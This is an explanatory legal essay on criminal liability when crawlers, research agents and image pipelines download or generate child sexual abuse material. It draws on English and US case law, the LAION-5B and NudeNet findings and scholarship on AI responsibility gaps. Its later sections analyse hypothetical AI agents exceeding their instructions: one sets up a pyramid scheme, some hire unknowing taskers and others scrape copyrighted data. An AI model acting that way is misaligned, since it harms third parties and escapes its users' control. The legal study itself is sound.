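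A large enough collection is practically certain to contain something illegal, but how suspicious any one file is depends on the share of files that are illegal. In the crawler's case, each image is still 99.9999% likely to be legal. If half the pictures on a website were illegal, 20 downloads would be practically certain to include at least one illegal file, and each of the 20 would have a 50% chance of being illegal.

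Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, examined this kind of certainty in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualised knowledge, the awareness that an act will harm a particular victim, from statistical knowledge, the awareness that an activity will almost certainly harm somebody. For example, the owner of a large construction project may confidently predict that some workers will be seriously injured or die. People do not ordinarily call the owner reckless for going ahead, let alone say that the owner knowingly killed someone. Simons defends, with qualifications, the view that acting with individualised knowledge is generally much worse than acting with statistical knowledge.

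Prosecutors seem to share the intuition. Just Security describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and chose to save money. The charge required recklessness, not knowledge that anyone would die, but the jury still acquitted the company.

Possession differs from these examples because the crawler's illegal files are already on its disks, while the construction owner is predicting accidents that have not happened. Suppose someone agrees to store ten sealed boxes after a reliable warning that one contains illegal pictures. They know they have illegal pictures, even though they do not know which box holds them. Federal law forbids possessing even one such image, so a prosecutor could argue that the crawler's operator has the knowledge the law requires.

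This is the best argument for counting statistical certainty as knowledge, but it would cover too many cases. A national courier company that carries billions of parcels can be practically certain that some contain illegal pictures. If that certainty counted as knowledge, the company would knowingly transport CSAM every year, yet the Supreme Court in *X-Citement* thought it absurd to convict a courier who did not know what was in the box. The person with ten boxes also differs from the courier because they can open them all in a few minutes, and each box has a one-in-ten chance of being the illegal one.

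The Model Penal Code also supports judging knowledge one file at a time. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes it does not exist. The operator could honestly say of any single picture that it was almost certainly innocent.

The problem resembles the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, even though one ticket is certain to win. Criminal charges usually concern particular images, so a court would probably ask what the defendant knew about those images rather than about the whole collection. On that view, statistical certainty that a collection contains illegal images is not by itself knowledge of the file in the indictment.

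The belief that its collection almost certainly contains illegal images can still help to convict an operator. That belief arguably satisfies the first part of the *Global-Tech* test, and if the operator then removes its filter to avoid learning which images are illegal, a jury could find wilful blindness. The operator's best reply would be that the relevant fact is whether a particular image is illegal, and that it never thought this probable of any one image.

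In England, prosecutors hardly need the odds to prove possession, because under *Okoro* it is enough that the operator knows it has a group of images and can open them. The odds matter for the defence, which depends on whether the operator had cause to suspect the particular photograph in the charge. A one-in-a-million chance that a given picture is illegal is a poor reason to suspect it. A prosecutor would reply that someone who knows a batch contains illegal pictures has cause to suspect the whole batch. This dispute would not arise over one evening's work by the research agent, where the chance that there was even one illegal picture was one in a thousand.

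### What dataset operators found, and what they did next

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets for training AI models. The best known, LAION-5B, listed more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION said it had filtered the links for illegal content before release and that the dataset held no images. Public chats reviewed by 404 Media show that LAION's leaders knew their datasets might pick up CSAM. They therefore knew of the risk, and had taken some steps against it, before anyone gave them a count of the links to CSAM.

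The count came in December 2023 from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, set out the findings. The published figures vary because they measure different things:

- The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* refers to "hundreds of known images".
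- 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) gives more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of which (1,008) outside reviewers had confirmed.
- heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives 1,673 references, which matches neither of those totals.

All of these are likely undercounts. The researchers examined only a subset of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). They also identified the images by matching hashes, which can only find pictures that someone has already catalogued.

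LAION took the dataset offline at once and asked users to delete their copies. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking it against lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), LAION removed 2,236 links from a dataset of 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

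That is about one link in 2.5 million, so the assumption of one in a million is plausible. At LAION's rate, a collection of a billion images would contain about 400 illegal ones. The true share was probably higher, because lists of known material miss anything new. LAION had also filtered its data, so an unfiltered collection would probably have a higher share still.

LAION had a good answer to a charge of possession because it distributed links, but people who had used those links to download the images had no such answer. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. This gave downloaders statistical knowledge, meaning they could know that their collections contained CSAM without knowing which files were illegal.

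Before the study, someone who held a full copy of LAION-5B could plausibly say that they had trusted LAION's filters. Anyone who read the study knew that the collection had contained confirmed illegal images and that a remedy existed. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory urged people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them. A reader who still kept the files and refused to have them checked would look much more like Pentalpha.

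The NudeNet dataset was much smaller but had a much higher share of illegal images. Researchers used its more than 700,000 images to build nudity-detection software. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found about 680 known or suspected CSAM images in the dataset. That is roughly one in a thousand, about 2,400 times the share of links that LAION removed. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

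The academic file-sharing site that distributed NudeNet took the dataset down after the Centre sent it a removal notice. By then, researchers had been able to download it for about six years. Those who did wanted a collection of sexual images and knew they had one. Under *X-Citement*, that would not prove they knew any of the people shown were children. In England, they would have had to prove they had no cause to suspect that any were children. Many would have had a strong case, because the dataset came from an academic source and other researchers had published work based on it.

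Amazon found suspected illegal material in its training data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the company had sent hundreds of thousands of reports the previous year to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Amazon said it had gathered the data from outside sources and removed the suspected material before training its models. It also said it deliberately set its scanning to flag too much, so the number of reports is not a count of illegal files.

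Amazon knew of only a general risk until scanning gave it a list of specific files that it could remove. A competitor that collected similar data without scanning it would have made no reports and could more easily have claimed ignorance, although its models might have trained on the same pictures. Even Amazon's knowledge had a large gap. The National Center complained that the company's reports did not include where the images had come from, so investigators could do little with them.

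## Making: who creates a file that software downloads or generates

For more than 20 years, English courts have held that someone who downloads an illegal picture, or opens it on a screen, has made one. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "make", which covers the image pipeline, because it produces new pictures, but not the crawler, which copies pictures that other people put online. The maximum sentence for making an indecent photograph of a child is ten years in prison, against five for possessing one, and a person charged with making loses several defences.

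### From downloads to pop-ups

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally made it an offence to take indecent photographs of children or pass them on. In 1994, Parliament added the verb "to make" and extended the Act to pseudo-photographs, images that appear to be photographs, whether produced by computer graphics or another process. According to Gillespie's *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, commentators first thought the new verb applied only to pseudo-photographs.

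In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal rejected the view that making an image means creating an original one. The defendant had downloaded pictures from a website, saved them on a floppy disk and printed some. He admitted possessing them but denied making them. The judges gave "make" its ordinary meaning of causing something to exist. Bowden's computer now held a file that had not been there before, so he had made it. They added that downloading could bring pictures into the country that nobody there had seen. Gillespie accepts that the ruling is technically correct but doubts this last point, because a court cannot know which pictures are already in the country.

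Two appeals that the court heard together in 2002, both summarised in Casemine's *Regina v. Smith*, took the idea further. Smith had opened an email attachment, and Jayson had looked at pictures on websites while his browser saved them in its cache. Smith warned that under a broad reading, innocent people would be liable for opening attachments they never asked for. Jayson argued that he had not meant to store anything and that a picture on a screen is only briefly in the computer's memory. The prosecution replied that a person who understood computers should not escape liability because a copy was temporary.

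Smith and Jayson both lost. The judges agreed that someone who opens an attachment without knowing what it contains is innocent, but Smith's emails showed that he had asked for illegal images. Jayson had deliberately called the pictures up on his screen, so it made no difference whether he planned to keep the cached copies. New York's highest court later held in *Kent* that looking at such images on a web page is not possession, but in England the same conduct can be the more serious offence of making.

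The *Jayson* ruling may cover a picture that is never saved to disk, because the judges described displaying it on the screen as an act of making. Gillespie treats that remark as not binding on later courts, because browsers at the time always left a cached file too. Gillespie also objects that a person watching a television programme is viewing it, not making it. The question matters for cloud browsers because they show the user a live view of a remote machine and may save nothing on the user's own device.

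### The test for a guilty mind

A broad definition of making needs a fault requirement. The court in *Atkins* had already ruled out liability for unintentional making. The court in *Smith* then required a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image "is, or is likely to be" an indecent photograph of a child.

In *Harrison* (2007), the Court of Appeal applied that test to images that arrived automatically. The defendant admitted browsing pornography sites, but some of the illegal images on his computer might have come from pop-ups, windows that a website opens on its own. He said that the images had shocked him and he did not know his computer was storing them in its cache. The court upheld his convictions. It concluded that the jury must have disbelieved him about the cache, and it did not accept that he was unaware of pop-ups. The only remaining question was whether he knew that some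 pop-ups were likely to show children, and his search terms helped to prove that he did.

Gillespie summarises the case as one of knowingly allowing pop-ups that are likely to be illegal. The prosecution therefore has to prove two things:

- The defendant deliberately did something that caused the image to exist.
- The defendant knew at the time that the image was illegal or was likely to be.

After *Harrison*, a deployer cannot avoid liability merely because its agent chose which page to open, since Harrison had not chosen the pop-ups either. The deployer of the research agent is safe because nobody expects illegal images on a holiday-rental site. If reviewers had repeatedly confirmed illegal images on one site and the deployer kept sending the agent there, both parts of the test could be met.

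The crawler is a harder case. *Smith* refers to "the image made", which suggests judging each picture separately. But the question in *Harrison* was whether the defendant knew that some of the pop-ups were likely to be illegal, and the crawler's operator can be practically certain that some of the billion images it downloads are. If certainty about the batch were enough, the operator would be making CSAM every time it ran the crawler, and a court would probably not go that far. Harrison's searches pointed towards illegal material, so the judges were not considering odds of one in a million and had no reason to separate the risk across a batch from the risk in each picture.

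Gillespie notes that the courts have never explained why they extended the fault element from intention to likelihood. For the offence of handling stolen goods, believing that the goods are probably stolen is not enough. However, Parliament wrote a knowledge requirement into that offence, whereas the 1978 Act left the courts to supply the fault element. Gillespie says that "likely" can amount to recklessness and defends the result on public policy grounds, because the Act exists to protect children.

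### Defences that disappear

Gillespie's main criticism concerns prosecutors' choice of charge. In one of the article's examples, Karl downloads an illegal photograph from a website, and Lee asks someone to post him a print of the same photograph. Their conduct is equally harmful, but a prosecutor would charge Karl with making and Lee with possession. Only Lee could use the three defences in section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, if the facts supported one:

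- He had a legitimate reason for having the photograph.
- He had not seen it and had no knowledge or cause to suspect that it was indecent.
- Someone sent it to him unasked, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

Someone in Karl's position who had a good reason for the download would depend on the prosecutor's discretion. The article calls this a potential injustice.

A making charge allows fewer defences than a possession charge, but this matters less to people who did not know what they had. Under *Okoro*, a defendant charged with possession must prove that they did not know what the files showed, whereas on a making charge the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the image was likely to be illegal. An engineer who has never looked at the image pipeline's output may therefore be better off facing a making charge.

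The people most exposed to liability know what they are opening and have a good reason to open it. Suppose the research agent's deployer receives a hash match, and an employee opens the file to check it. Under *Smith*, opening it makes a new image, and the employee knows that the image is probably illegal. "Legitimate reason" is a defence to possessing the file but not to making the copy on the screen. The 1978 Act has a separate exception for making an image when necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but it is narrower, and the employee would have to prove that it applied.

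The public-protection argument for *Bowden* is that each download adds to the circulation of abuse images, so the law should reach everyone who causes a copy to exist. Prosecutors also had a practical reason to charge making, which at the time carried three years in prison, compared with at most six months for possession. Gillespie thinks they almost certainly chose the heavier charge because the internet had made the lighter penalty look inadequate.

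That reason has weakened because Parliament raised both maximums in 2000 and the courts now sentence downloading as if it were possession. Public protection is still a good argument for convicting people who recklessly download illegal images, but it does little to explain why an employee checking an alert should have a weaker defence than someone who received the same picture by post.

### Generated images in American law

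English law applies to the image pipeline whether or not the picture shows a real child. A generated image that appears to be a photograph is a pseudo-photograph, which the Act treats the same way as a photograph. The UK government states in its factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM are already crimes. Images that are obviously drawings or renderings fall under a separate 2009 statute.

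In the United States, it matters a great deal whether an image shows a real child, because the First Amendment protects most speech, including pictures. The Supreme Court allows the government to ban CSAM that shows real children, and even possessing it at home, because producing it involves abuse and circulating it harms the victims again. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered images that involved no child and were not legally obscene.

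Congress responded in 2003 with a separate obscenity statute, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess an obscene depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the minor exists. An image is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a 1973 test. The average person, applying community standards, must find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex. It must show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and taken as a whole it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

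In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated CSAM to a child's account. Investigators traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors alleged that he had produced the images on his own laptop with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing them, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

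The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The judges applied *Stanley*, the 1969 ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government argued that virtual images help offenders groom children, normalise abuse, sustain the market for real CSAM and make real victims harder to identify. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected each argument in *Free Speech Coalition* (2002). They had misgivings about applying that ruling to present-day generators but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

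The other charges remained in place, so Anderegg has a constitutional defence for keeping the images at home but still faces trial for producing them there. The court did not decide whether *Stanley* also limits the production charge, because the appeal concerned only the possession charge.

A company that stores a generated image on a server would gain little from this ruling, because the judges relied on the privacy of the home. The government had conceded that its possession charge rested solely on what Anderegg kept there. The judges also accepted earlier decisions that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to receive it or move it across state lines. Anderegg ran the generator on his own computer, whereas a cloud user receives each picture from a company's machine, possibly in another state. Even a cloud user at home is therefore in a weaker position than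 Anderegg was.

The ruling may not protect images of real children either, because the government conceded that none of the images in the charges showed an actual child. Federal law separately bans morphed images, in which someone has altered an innocent picture of a real child. The Supreme Court did not rule on that ban in *Free Speech Coalition* because nobody challenged it, but it remarked that morphed images affect the interests of real children. If the retailer's software sent catalogue photographs of child models to the generator for editing, an illegal result could count as a morphed image even if nobody intended it.

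Two of the three judges also pointed to research that had found CSAM in a major dataset used to train image generators, and suggested that demand for AI-generated images might therefore increase demand for images of real abuse. The Supreme Court allowed bans on possessing real CSAM at home partly to shrink the market for it, so evidence of such a link could weaken the protection Anderegg received. The two judges said the record in his case did not contain enough evidence to settle the matter.

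### The UK offence aimed at image generators

The UK has also created an offence that applies before anyone has generated an image. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it a crime to build or modify a thing "for use for" creating child sexual abuse images or helping someone to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also a crime. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

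A person accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Someone who received a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence covers making or adapting a generator, presumably because a person who does so knows what it is for. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. Another part of the Act lets ministers authorise testing.

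The words "for use for" are important because ordinary image generators can be misused. The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce CSAM. The Act does not contain the word "optimise" or a general exemption for developers. Developers instead rely on the words "for use for", which a court would probably read as excluding generators built for other purposes. The same reading would protect a retailer that tuned a generator on its own catalogue to make product pictures.

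The retailer would face greater legal risk if it had downloaded a free model that a stranger had secretly adapted to produce illegal images. It would possess a prohibited generator even if it used the model only to advertise furniture. It would then have to prove that it did not know about the adaptation and had no reason to suspect it. This would be much easier if the model had come from a reputable source, with records of who had changed it, than if it had come from an anonymous one.

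Under section 46C, if a company commits the offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, that person is also guilty. Consent and connivance both imply awareness, so a director who never learned what the model was would not be liable under this section, even if a more careful director would have asked.

The new offence did not take effect when the Act became law, and according to the government's May 2026 factsheet, these adapted models were not yet illegal. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, gives 29 April as the date of royal assent and 29 June as the start date for the first group of provisions, with others to follow in stages. Under section 255 of the Act, ministers decide when the generator offence starts in England and Wales. In late August, the official text still marked the offence as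 prospective, meaning not in force. Powell, in *MOJ circular*, reported on 9 November that four other sections had taken effect, including new pornography offences, but did not list this one. There is no clear evidence that the generator offence has come into force since August, and it would not normally apply to conduct before its start date.

### Who made the pipeline's picture?

When the retailer's image pipeline produces its illegal picture, it creates at least two files. The generator makes the first on the developer's server, and the retailer's software downloads the second. Under *Bowden*, each is a newly made image. Software, not a person, assembled the request from a product description, so a prosecutor would have to find the deliberate act elsewhere.

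| Human act | How it led to an image | What the person knew about the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff release the generator | It produces pictures for every customer | Rare failures and misuse are possible |
| An employee writes a product description | The software sends it to the generator | Nothing that suggests an illegal picture |
| An engineer schedules the nightly run | Every picture results from the schedule | The output should be product pictures |
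| A manager allows another run after an illegal result | Only later pictures result from this decision | Depends on how likely a repeat is |
| An employee opens the saved file | A new copy appears on the screen | Depends on any alert or preview |

The engineer's decision to schedule the run is the best candidate. It was deliberate, and it caused every picture that followed, even though the engineer did not choose any of them. In that respect it resembles Harrison's decision to keep browsing. But the engineer had no reason to think an illegal picture was likely, so the second part of the English test is not met. The result is the same under American law, because section 1466A punishes a person who "knowingly" produces the image. So probably no one is guilty of making the picture on the first night.

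The legal position can change once somebody finds the illegal picture. Suppose the pipeline had produced a million pictures over 100 nights, and only one was illegal. That record suggests about a 1% chance of another the next night, which is hard to call likely. But if the logs show that a particular product description led to the illegal picture, a repeat may be much more likely when the software sends that description again. A manager who knowingly allows that is at serious legal risk.

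The manager might reply that letting a scheduled program run is not an act. *Harrison* somewhat helps the prosecution, because the defendant there knowingly allowed pop-ups to appear. English law also sometimes punishes people for failing to deal with a danger they created by accident. In a 1983 case, the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress on fire and moved to another room. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that set up a pipeline, learned that it was producing illegal pictures and left it running.

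If the retailer's software automatically posts each night's pictures to its online shop, the company may also face a charge of distributing or showing the illegal one. Gillespie explains that the prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally distributed images, but not that the defendant knew they were likely to be indecent. The retailer intended to publish its pictures, so it would have to rely on the statutory defences that apply to distribution.

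## Acts that no person directed

On the night the image pipeline first produced a picture that is illegal to possess, probably nobody committed a crime by making it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that they cannot predict what a learning machine will do, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for their behaviour. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and criminal law.

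### The argument for a responsibility gap

For an agent that does something criminal on its own, the argument runs as follows:

1. A crime requires a person who both does the forbidden act and has the required fault.
2. An AI agent is not a person in law.
3. The user did not intend the act.
4. The developer did not foresee it.
5. Therefore nobody is guilty.

Most serious crimes require both an act and fault, but the guilty person does not have to perform the act physically. For example, someone who trains a dog to snatch handbags is a thief.

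An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, but the people involved still can be, just as a person who shoots someone can be prosecuted even though the gun cannot. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) records that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not adopt the idea.

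The claim about the user is weaker, because many offences do not require intention. A user who hopes the agent will avoid illegal pictures but knows it will probably download some could satisfy the test in English law for making them.

Whether the developer foresaw the act depends on how specifically the act is described. Engineers do not foresee which tampered page an agent will open or when, but many foresee that browser agents will sometimes open one, and Anthropic warns its customers about this. Such general foresight may be enough for negligence, but it is not the same as knowing about a particular file.

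The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. The argument leaves out the deployer. It also covers only the user's intent and the developer's foresight, which leaves out a user who foresaw the act without intending it. To repair the argument, a defender would have to show that nobody connected with the system had the fault that the offence requires.

Sometimes no person directed the act, but that does not always leave a gap in responsibility. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people regard most harm caused by machines as accidental. They reserve the term "Hard AI Crime" for cases in which a machine does what would be a crime for a human and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. This could happen because too many people contributed for a court to separate their roles, or because each person's carelessness was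 too slight to punish. In one of their examples, two expert programmers write separate pieces of code for a self-driving car. The pieces interact in a way that neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts steering at people in striped shirts.

By this standard, the research agent's download is not a Hard AI Crime, because the intruders who planted the image are criminals even if the police never find them. The crawler's copying is not one either, because the people who put the illegal pictures online are also criminals. The image pipeline is the hard case, because no illegal picture existed until the generator made one. If the retailer and the developer both took reasonable care, there is no culprit.

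### The bot that bought ecstasy

Swiss authorities dealt with an early case of a program that bought illegal goods without specific instructions to do so. In 2014 the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a bot called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace. The bot picked items at random and had them posted to an art gallery in St Gallen, which displayed them. Its purchases included ecstasy and a Hungarian passport.

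According to Abbott and Sarch, the police learned of the exhibition from social media and seized the bot and everything it had bought. The authorities later returned the bot and its purchases, apparently including the passport, but kept the ecstasy. They did not charge the artists.

The prosecutor called possession of the ecstasy "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" about the exhibition's themes. In offering this justification, the prosecutor assumed that people possessed the drug. The prosecutor did not conclude that the bot was the real buyer, or that its random selection broke the link between the artists and the purchase. There was little need to decide either point, because once the parcel arrived, the artists and the gallery knew what they had and chose to exhibit it.

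The decision therefore offers little reassurance to anyone running an agent, because it was one prosecutor's judgement about one exhibition and no court had to agree with it. A retailer whose software generates an illegal picture has no comparable public purpose, and a gallery that displayed CSAM to start a debate could hardly expect similar treatment. Abbott and Sarch add that in the United States, prosecutors could also have charged the people who supplied the bitcoin and hosted the exhibition.

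The artists are also an awkward example of people who did not direct their software, because they sent a program with money into a market that sold drugs to see what it would buy. Abbott and Sarch therefore imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. After learning from students' online discussions, it orders radioactive material, and students die. The programmers and the university have lawful aims and take reasonable care. Abbott and Sarch conclude that existing criminal law could not hold any of them liable.

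### Doctrines that reach the person behind the machine

Criminal law has long had ways to convict someone who did not physically commit the offence. The closest fit for AI is innocent agency, under which a person who uses an unknowing intermediary to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Krook illustrates it with an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She knew nothing about the poison, ate part of the apple and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another to do a criminal act.

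Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent. The doctrine would certainly cover a user who tells an agent to collect illegal files, but prosecutors may not need it. As Abbott and Sarch point out, if the AI is merely a tool, its user has committed the crime directly, like someone who hits another person with a rock. Innocent agency also requires the person behind the act to intend the prohibited result, or at least know that it will happen. Saunders met this requirement because he knew the apple was poisoned, but the user comparing holiday rentals did not know that one of the websites was malicious.

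A second doctrine, natural and probable consequences, extends the liability of people who already have a part in a crime. If Ann deliberately helps Bob with a theft and Bob also commits a murder, some American courts will convict Ann of the murder if it was reasonably foreseeable. English law now makes it harder to convict her. Krook relies on a 1985 ruling under which Ann could be convicted if she foresaw that Bob might commit the murder. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016) and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention.

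This doctrine could apply to a user who sends an agent to steal customer records if the agent also brings back something worse. Even then it fits awkwardly, because it covers people who help another criminal, and an agent cannot be a criminal. Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence for such users, "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI". They model it on felony murder, under which a burglar can be guilty of murder if a startled householder dies of a heart attack. Both approaches require an initial crime, so neither would cover a user who only asked an agent to compare rental prices.

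Recklessness does not require an earlier crime. Suppose a deployer's own tests show that its agent often downloads illegal pictures from a certain type of website, and the deployer releases it without a filter because a filter would slow it down. That is reckless, but whether it is a crime depends on the offence. Recklessness is enough for some forms of homicide, and Gillespie thinks it can be enough for making an indecent photograph in England. It is not enough for the US offence of knowingly possessing CSAM, so the same decision could be a crime in England but not in the US.

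The remaining possibility is to treat the agent like an employee. American companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly to benefit the company. English law has traditionally been narrower and required fault among a company's most senior people. Both rules base the company's guilt on a person's, so neither rule makes the company guilty if nobody there has a guilty mind. Mukherjee and Chang add that an AI "agent" is not an agent in the legal sense, because agency is a relationship between two consenting persons.

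Prosecutors faced a version of this problem after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang cite the case as a warning that blame may fall on whichever human is closest to the machine, however little control that person had. But the driver's job was to watch the road, a role with no equivalent in the image pipeline, and federal investigators attributed the crash to the driver's distraction.

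### Convicting the AI itself

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models for dealing with crimes that involve AI:

- Perpetration via another treats the AI as an innocent agent and convicts the person who used it.
- Natural-probable-consequence liability convicts programmers or users of an offence that they should have foreseen. They may have been merely negligent, or the AI may have departed from a crime that they had planned.
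- Direct liability convicts the AI itself if it meets every element of the offence, including the mental element.

Perpetration via another is sound law, but it does not apply when nobody intended the act. Natural-probable-consequence liability can rest on negligence only for offences that punish negligence, and knowing possession is not one of them. Abbott and Sarch also find the label odd, since the traditional doctrine applies only to people who already meant to take part in a crime.

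Hallevy defends direct liability, his most radical proposal, by comparing AI with corporations, which the law convicts even though they have no minds. The comparison fails because a corporation has money to pay a fine and employees whose knowledge a court can attribute to it. To convict the research agent, a court would have to decide what it means for software to "know" that a picture is illegal, and it would then have nobody to fine or imprison.

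Abbott and Sarch take the idea of convicting an AI more seriously than most critics, arguing that it could deter crime and express society's condemnation of the harm. They also answer the familiar objection that software cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. They reply that on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition, punishment must involve consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and a prisoner who welcomes prison is still being punished. They then consider whether an AI has interests that a court could harm. On Philippa Foot's account of living things, what is good for a plant depends on how it functions, and one might extend this to software. Joel Feinberg thought that only a being with some capacity for belief or desire could have interests of its own. Abbott and Sarch do not choose between these views.

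They reject punishing AI because legislators would have to give it some form of legal personality and invent a machine equivalent of a guilty mind. People might also start to expect AI to follow social norms that it cannot follow, and a legal status that began with only duties might gradually come to include rights. Krook adds that if a court punished one copy of an agent, the user could open a new chat and carry on, whereas punishing the whole model would penalise every other copy for something it had not done.

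Abbott and Sarch would make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner or, failing that, the developer and then the user. The law would give this person duties of supervision and care and punish them for neglecting those duties.

The proposal would make it easier to find a defendant. But if the Responsible Person is guilty only when negligent, Hard AI Crime remains unpunished, because it includes cases in which everyone took reasonable care. Convicting the person without negligence would punish someone who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch consider strict criminal liability, perhaps limited to fines, but have "serious reservations" about it. They generally prefer civil liability, or a compensation fund like the American one for people injured by vaccines.

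The default rule would also make the image generator's developer the Responsible Person, because the generator is a commercial product. This would be odd, since the retailer decided to run it every night without checking the output.

### Agents that hire people

Krook is mainly concerned about an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people to carry out parts of it. An agent with a credit card and an account on a freelance platform can pay someone to rent storage space or deliver a parcel. Each of these workers, whom Krook calls taskers, may see only one harmless-looking step and would then be an innocent agent too.

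The paper analyzes five scenarios. In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The table shows who Krook thinks would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime that the user did not want | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user deliberately sets the agent to commit a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
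| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions together | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook also counts the AI agent as a party in each scenario, which makes 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, while in the other ten liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. Krook concludes that there is a clear gap and that the law needs reform.

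The count exaggerates the problem. Five of the nine outcomes without liability belong to the AI agent, which could never have been a defendant. The number of parties who escape liability is also a poor measure of a gap, since a robbery with one guilty robber and three innocent bystanders has no gap. The unwanted pyramid scheme is the best example of a gap in liability, provided that the taskers suspected nothing. An unidentified user may well be guilty, and the difficulty in that case is finding them.

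Krook would make users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for harm on a scale that threatens society. Krook would also make it an offence to deliberately bypass an AI's safeguards. One model is the UK's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was not at fault. The keeper of another kind of animal can be liable if they knew about its dangerous traits.

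Krook concedes that a user may have no reason to think an agent dangerous if it has never misbehaved before. Making users criminally liable for well-known risks creates a further problem, because many people now know that agents sometimes open tampered pages. Someone who used an agent to compare holiday rentals could become a criminal because of a picture they never saw. The user also has much less power to prevent the download than the deployer or developer does.

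### Reading fault from a system's design

Mukherjee and Chang want to use an AI system's design as evidence against people, rather than prosecute the system itself. Their "operational agency" framework examines three features of a system. The system's goals, such as the reward it was trained to maximise, help show what its makers intended. Its ability to predict outcomes helps show what they could have foreseen, especially if its logs contain risk scores or warnings. Its safeguards help show whether they took enough care. The framework then maps the links between developers, deployers, users and software, and weighs how much each person contributed to the harm.

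In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was innocent, but engineers may have trained the system to gather data as fast as possible and given it no way to check for permission. That would be evidence of the developer's negligence or even recklessness. The user is mainly at fault if they deliberately defeated strong safeguards, but the developer alone is at fault if its safeguards fail under an ordinary request.

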